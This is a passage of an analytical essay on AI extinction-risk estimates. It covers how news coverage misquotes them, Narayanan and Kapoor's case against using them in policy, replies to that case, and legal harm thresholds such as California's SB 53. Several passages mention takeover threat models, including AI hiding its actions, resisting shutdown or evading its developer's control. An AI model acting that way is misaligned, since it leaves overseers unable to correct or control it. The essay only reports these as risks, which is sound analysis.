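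Hubinger's deadline also changed in coverage of his estimate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his "within the next decade" and soon afterwards restates it as "by 2030", which is about six years earlier. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030. The summary at the top of *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (The News International, 2026) uses "within the decade", which could mean either.

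Other reports altered the probability. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’ Within 10 Years*, dropped "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the sentence Shendruk quotes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reduced it to a "non-zero chance". The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), is more careful, but read literally it gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is not what Hubinger meant. That chance must be at least as high as the chance that AI does kill everyone.

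The event being estimated often changes along with the number. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 podcast that there was a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through misuse of AI and conflict between states. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Scribner reports the range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which is close to what he meant. Shendruk lists it under P(doom), which she defines as the probability of human extinction. On that definition, 25% would mean 2 billion expected deaths, a figure Amodei's words do not support.

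Similarly, Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) has a headline about extinction but quotes Christiano on loss of control. Officials can avoid most of these errors by checking the original statement and recording the event, the deadline and any condition next to the number.

### Why two critics would leave the numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments must justify restrictions to the people who lose out from them. If officials stop companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, they can't justify this with a probability unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work, and think they may help private companies.

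People usually justify a probability with a record of similar events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer uses past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

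A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but their method relies on much shakier assumptions and does not address whether people would lose control of AI.

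Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters rely on personal judgement, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, or about 20 million to 980 million expected deaths. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

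Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem in how officials interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They argue that policymakers turn the numbers back into the vague fears that experts started with.

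### Whether a track record could replace an explanation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate just because the forecaster has often been right before. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, they say, and overestimating rare events barely affects a forecaster's score.

To illustrate the second problem, they imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call the second forecaster's minimum ε. It affects only a fraction ε of the forecasts, and adds a Brier penalty of roughly ε² to each of those, so the average scores differ by roughly ε³. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is therefore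 on the order of

$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = \frac{1}{0.01^6} = 10^{12}$$

The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With this score, the number is about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect the overestimation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the example makes detection unnecessarily hard. In it, the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each separately, and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A test of that size would be expensive but possible.

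The test would show which forecasters exaggerate rare events in general. But an AI takeover differs from anything in the test, so the better forecasters' skill may still not carry over to judging that risk.

### Replies to the objection

A government that declines to pay for a precaution acts as if the risk were too small to justify the cost, so defenders of the estimates often argue that refusing to give a number still implies one. But the decision implies only an upper limit on the risk, and working out that limit requires knowing how well officials expect the precaution to work. Suppose a programme costs $100 per person and an official expects it to remove 1% of the risk of death from AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, rejecting the programme makes sense only if the official puts the risk below 0.1%. An official who expected the programme to achieve nothing could reject it at any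 level of risk.

The reply does expose a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. A reader who commented on the essay also pointed out that nobody can be confident restrictions are unnecessary if the risk can't be estimated.

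Another reply is that inaction is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, so they discuss only why estimates might be too high. This rule is sensible when people mainly endanger themselves. But an AI developer may endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and those people could also ask the government to justify not acting. Uncertainty therefore doesn't automatically favour leaving developers alone. However, this is no reason to believe any particular estimate, and a government still has to weigh the certain drawbacks of a restriction against benefits it can't measure.

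Defenders also point out that governments already use expert judgement in climate and nuclear policy. The 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, for example, used panels of experts. Those experts judged how parts of existing machines behave, such as a reactor vessel under pressure, and engineers could test many of the parts. The comparison therefore supports using expert judgement in a model of an AI-assisted epidemic, where experiments can check some of the inputs, much more strongly than it supports relying on a single probability of takeover.

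A second reader of the essay argued that climate policy has another advantage. Analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions and then estimate what each measure would change. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product people want to buy. The reader concluded that the probabilistic approach was useless for AI.

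That criticism goes too far, because forecasters can state which policies they are assuming. Christiano did so in his lecture. His coin-flip estimate applied only to the fastest possible development, and he hoped governments would reduce the risk. The criticism is fair when someone gives a P(doom) without stating such assumptions, because readers then have to guess how much safety work the speaker expected.

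Together, the replies show that governments shouldn't rule out all expert probabilities, but they don't justify relying on the most quoted ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey average or a post on X can't by itself justify an expensive restriction. Their standard is less extreme than their title suggests. They ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing this.

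### Who gives a number and what they gain

Public estimates come from people who choose to announce one and whom journalists choose to quote. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it. Shendruk lists estimates from five prominent figures, ranging from "above 0%" (Sam Altman of OpenAI) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). The middle estimate, Elon Musk's 10–30%, is two to six times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

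A high figure can bring in money and attention. Dellinger notes that some of the researchers who warned of the danger work for non-profits that need donations, and that urgency helps with fundraising, though he adds that it would perhaps be too cynical to consider only this. A company that warns its product could end humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening and from who profits from them. One public database has recorded more than 1,600 incidents of such harms.

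A low or vague figure can also help a company avoid regulation or lawsuits by making the danger seem remote. Altman's "above 0%" commits him to almost nothing. When Christiano published his statement, some commenters on the forum LessWrong thought he had softened his language because he was now a director of OpenAI, while another found it stark compared with his earlier writing. He told one of them that he owned no OpenAI shares. That removes a financial motive, but a director may still have other reasons to choose his words carefully.

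Comparing people with different incentives is a better way to check the estimates than looking at motives alone, which can't show whether an estimate is wrong. The researchers in the 2023 survey had no campaign to fund, and the tournament's superforecasters could win prizes for good forecasting. Both groups' median estimates were much lower than those of most people on Shendruk's list, which suggests that worried people are overrepresented among public figures. But the medians were still too high to dismiss the danger.

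Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also affects surveys and tournaments. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. In the survey, researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines gave a median estimate of 5%. This is evidence against part of the explanation, though those researchers had still chosen a career in AI.

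Their argument about scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to give a high estimate. But nobody would be left to impose the penalty after human extinction, so forecasters have an incentive to put its probability near zero. They also object that such scoring rules reward forecasters for stating the mean of the probabilities they consider plausible, when the median might better express what they believe. The mean is the right choice for calculating expected deaths, as it was in Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's premises.

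Even one person's estimates can vary with the occasion. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the most quoted example. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from MIRI, quotes him as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as putting the risk above 50% in April 2024. In August 2026 he gave CNN a range of 10–20%, and said anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

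Experts sometimes give their own view on one occasion and a figure adjusted for other people's views on another, and the number alone doesn't show which it is. A campaigner can quote the higher figure and an opponent the lower one without misquoting anyone. Hinton calls the numbers guesses, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about precision but isn't evidence that the risk is small, because a guess can also be too low.

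### Decisions that need less precision

Some decisions come out the same across a wide range of estimates. An analyst can work out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost, and then ask whether the real risk is likely to be above that level. Suppose a rule for companies that make genetic material costs $10 million a year and removes 1% of the annual risk of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the rule has to save one life a year in expectation:

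$$\text{risk} \times 1\% \times 100{,}000 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{risk} = 0.1\%$$

The biologists and biosecurity experts in the 2025 epidemic study gave a median estimate of 0.3% even without new AI abilities, so the rule would pass on their estimate and on any other down to 0.1%. Someone who put the risk at 0.005% would still reject the rule. The calculation doesn't remove the disagreement, but it shows that disagreement affects this decision only when estimates fall on different sides of 0.1%.

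Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies is a good candidate. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing the weaknesses would take at least months. He fears that someone could steal the methods for building superintelligence, but stronger security would also prevent ordinary theft and espionage. He also proposed that developers stop improving their training algorithms while the weaknesses are fixed, but if the risk of takeover is negligible, that pause would sacrifice useful progress for very little benefit.

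The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also proposed testing whether policies would help if the risk is high. Publishing safety plans might be worth the small effort if the risk is 0.01% but far from adequate if it is 10%. A government that chose only measures acceptable to the least worried expert would in effect adopt that expert's estimate.

Governments can also use the estimates to rank dangers, even if the estimates contain some kinds of error. If experts overestimate every risk by a factor of five, the order stays the same. But the order can depend on the death toll experts are asked about. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A ministry planning food reserves and one planning for human survival could therefore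 reasonably use different rankings from the same forecasts.

Forecasts can also serve as early warnings if people can soon check them. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and significantly more than a 10% chance of takeover if developers go at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these two estimates imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover. No one can safely test the 30% figure, but people will know by November 2027 whether superintelligence has arrived, which will be some evidence of how well Christiano judges timing.

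Such questions need careful wording. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. They would prefer forecasts about how AI changes people's work or how much armies spend on it. Scribner lists abilities that AI would need to improve greatly for loss of control to occur, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Governments could decide in advance how to respond if testers find a given level of these abilities, without first agreeing on P(doom).

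### Death thresholds in law

Legislators have written death tolls into law without settling how likely those deaths are. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

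New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These thresholds join deaths and money with "or", as the two 2026 panels did, but the two parts are much better matched. At $10 million per life, California's 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, half its financial threshold. New York's original 100 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion, the same as its financial threshold. The thresholds also count serious injuries, which makes the human part of each easier to reach than this comparison suggests. California counts only harm from a single incident, whereas the Delphi study's wording allowed thousands of ordinary frauds or accidents to be added up to reach the threshold.

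With a threshold, developers know which harms to plan for, and they can follow it without an agreed probability of extinction. They still need some judgement, because SB 53 gives no percentage at which a risk becomes "material". A developer who puts the chance of an incident at one in a thousand has to decide whether that is enough. The threshold's low death toll makes the decision easier, since there is far more evidence about accidents and attacks that kill dozens of people than about ones that kill billions.

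Experts can also find harms that the law fails to cover. An Australian stress test of AI legislation used 64 experts to look for such gaps. There is firmer evidence on whether a law covers a particular harm than on how many people AI will kill. For example, whether an existing law makes anyone responsible for a fatal accident caused by an unsupervised AI agent depends largely on the text of the law, and a lawyer who disagrees with the panel can point to the relevant clause. How urgently parliament should close the gap still depends on how likely such accidents are and how many people they would kill.
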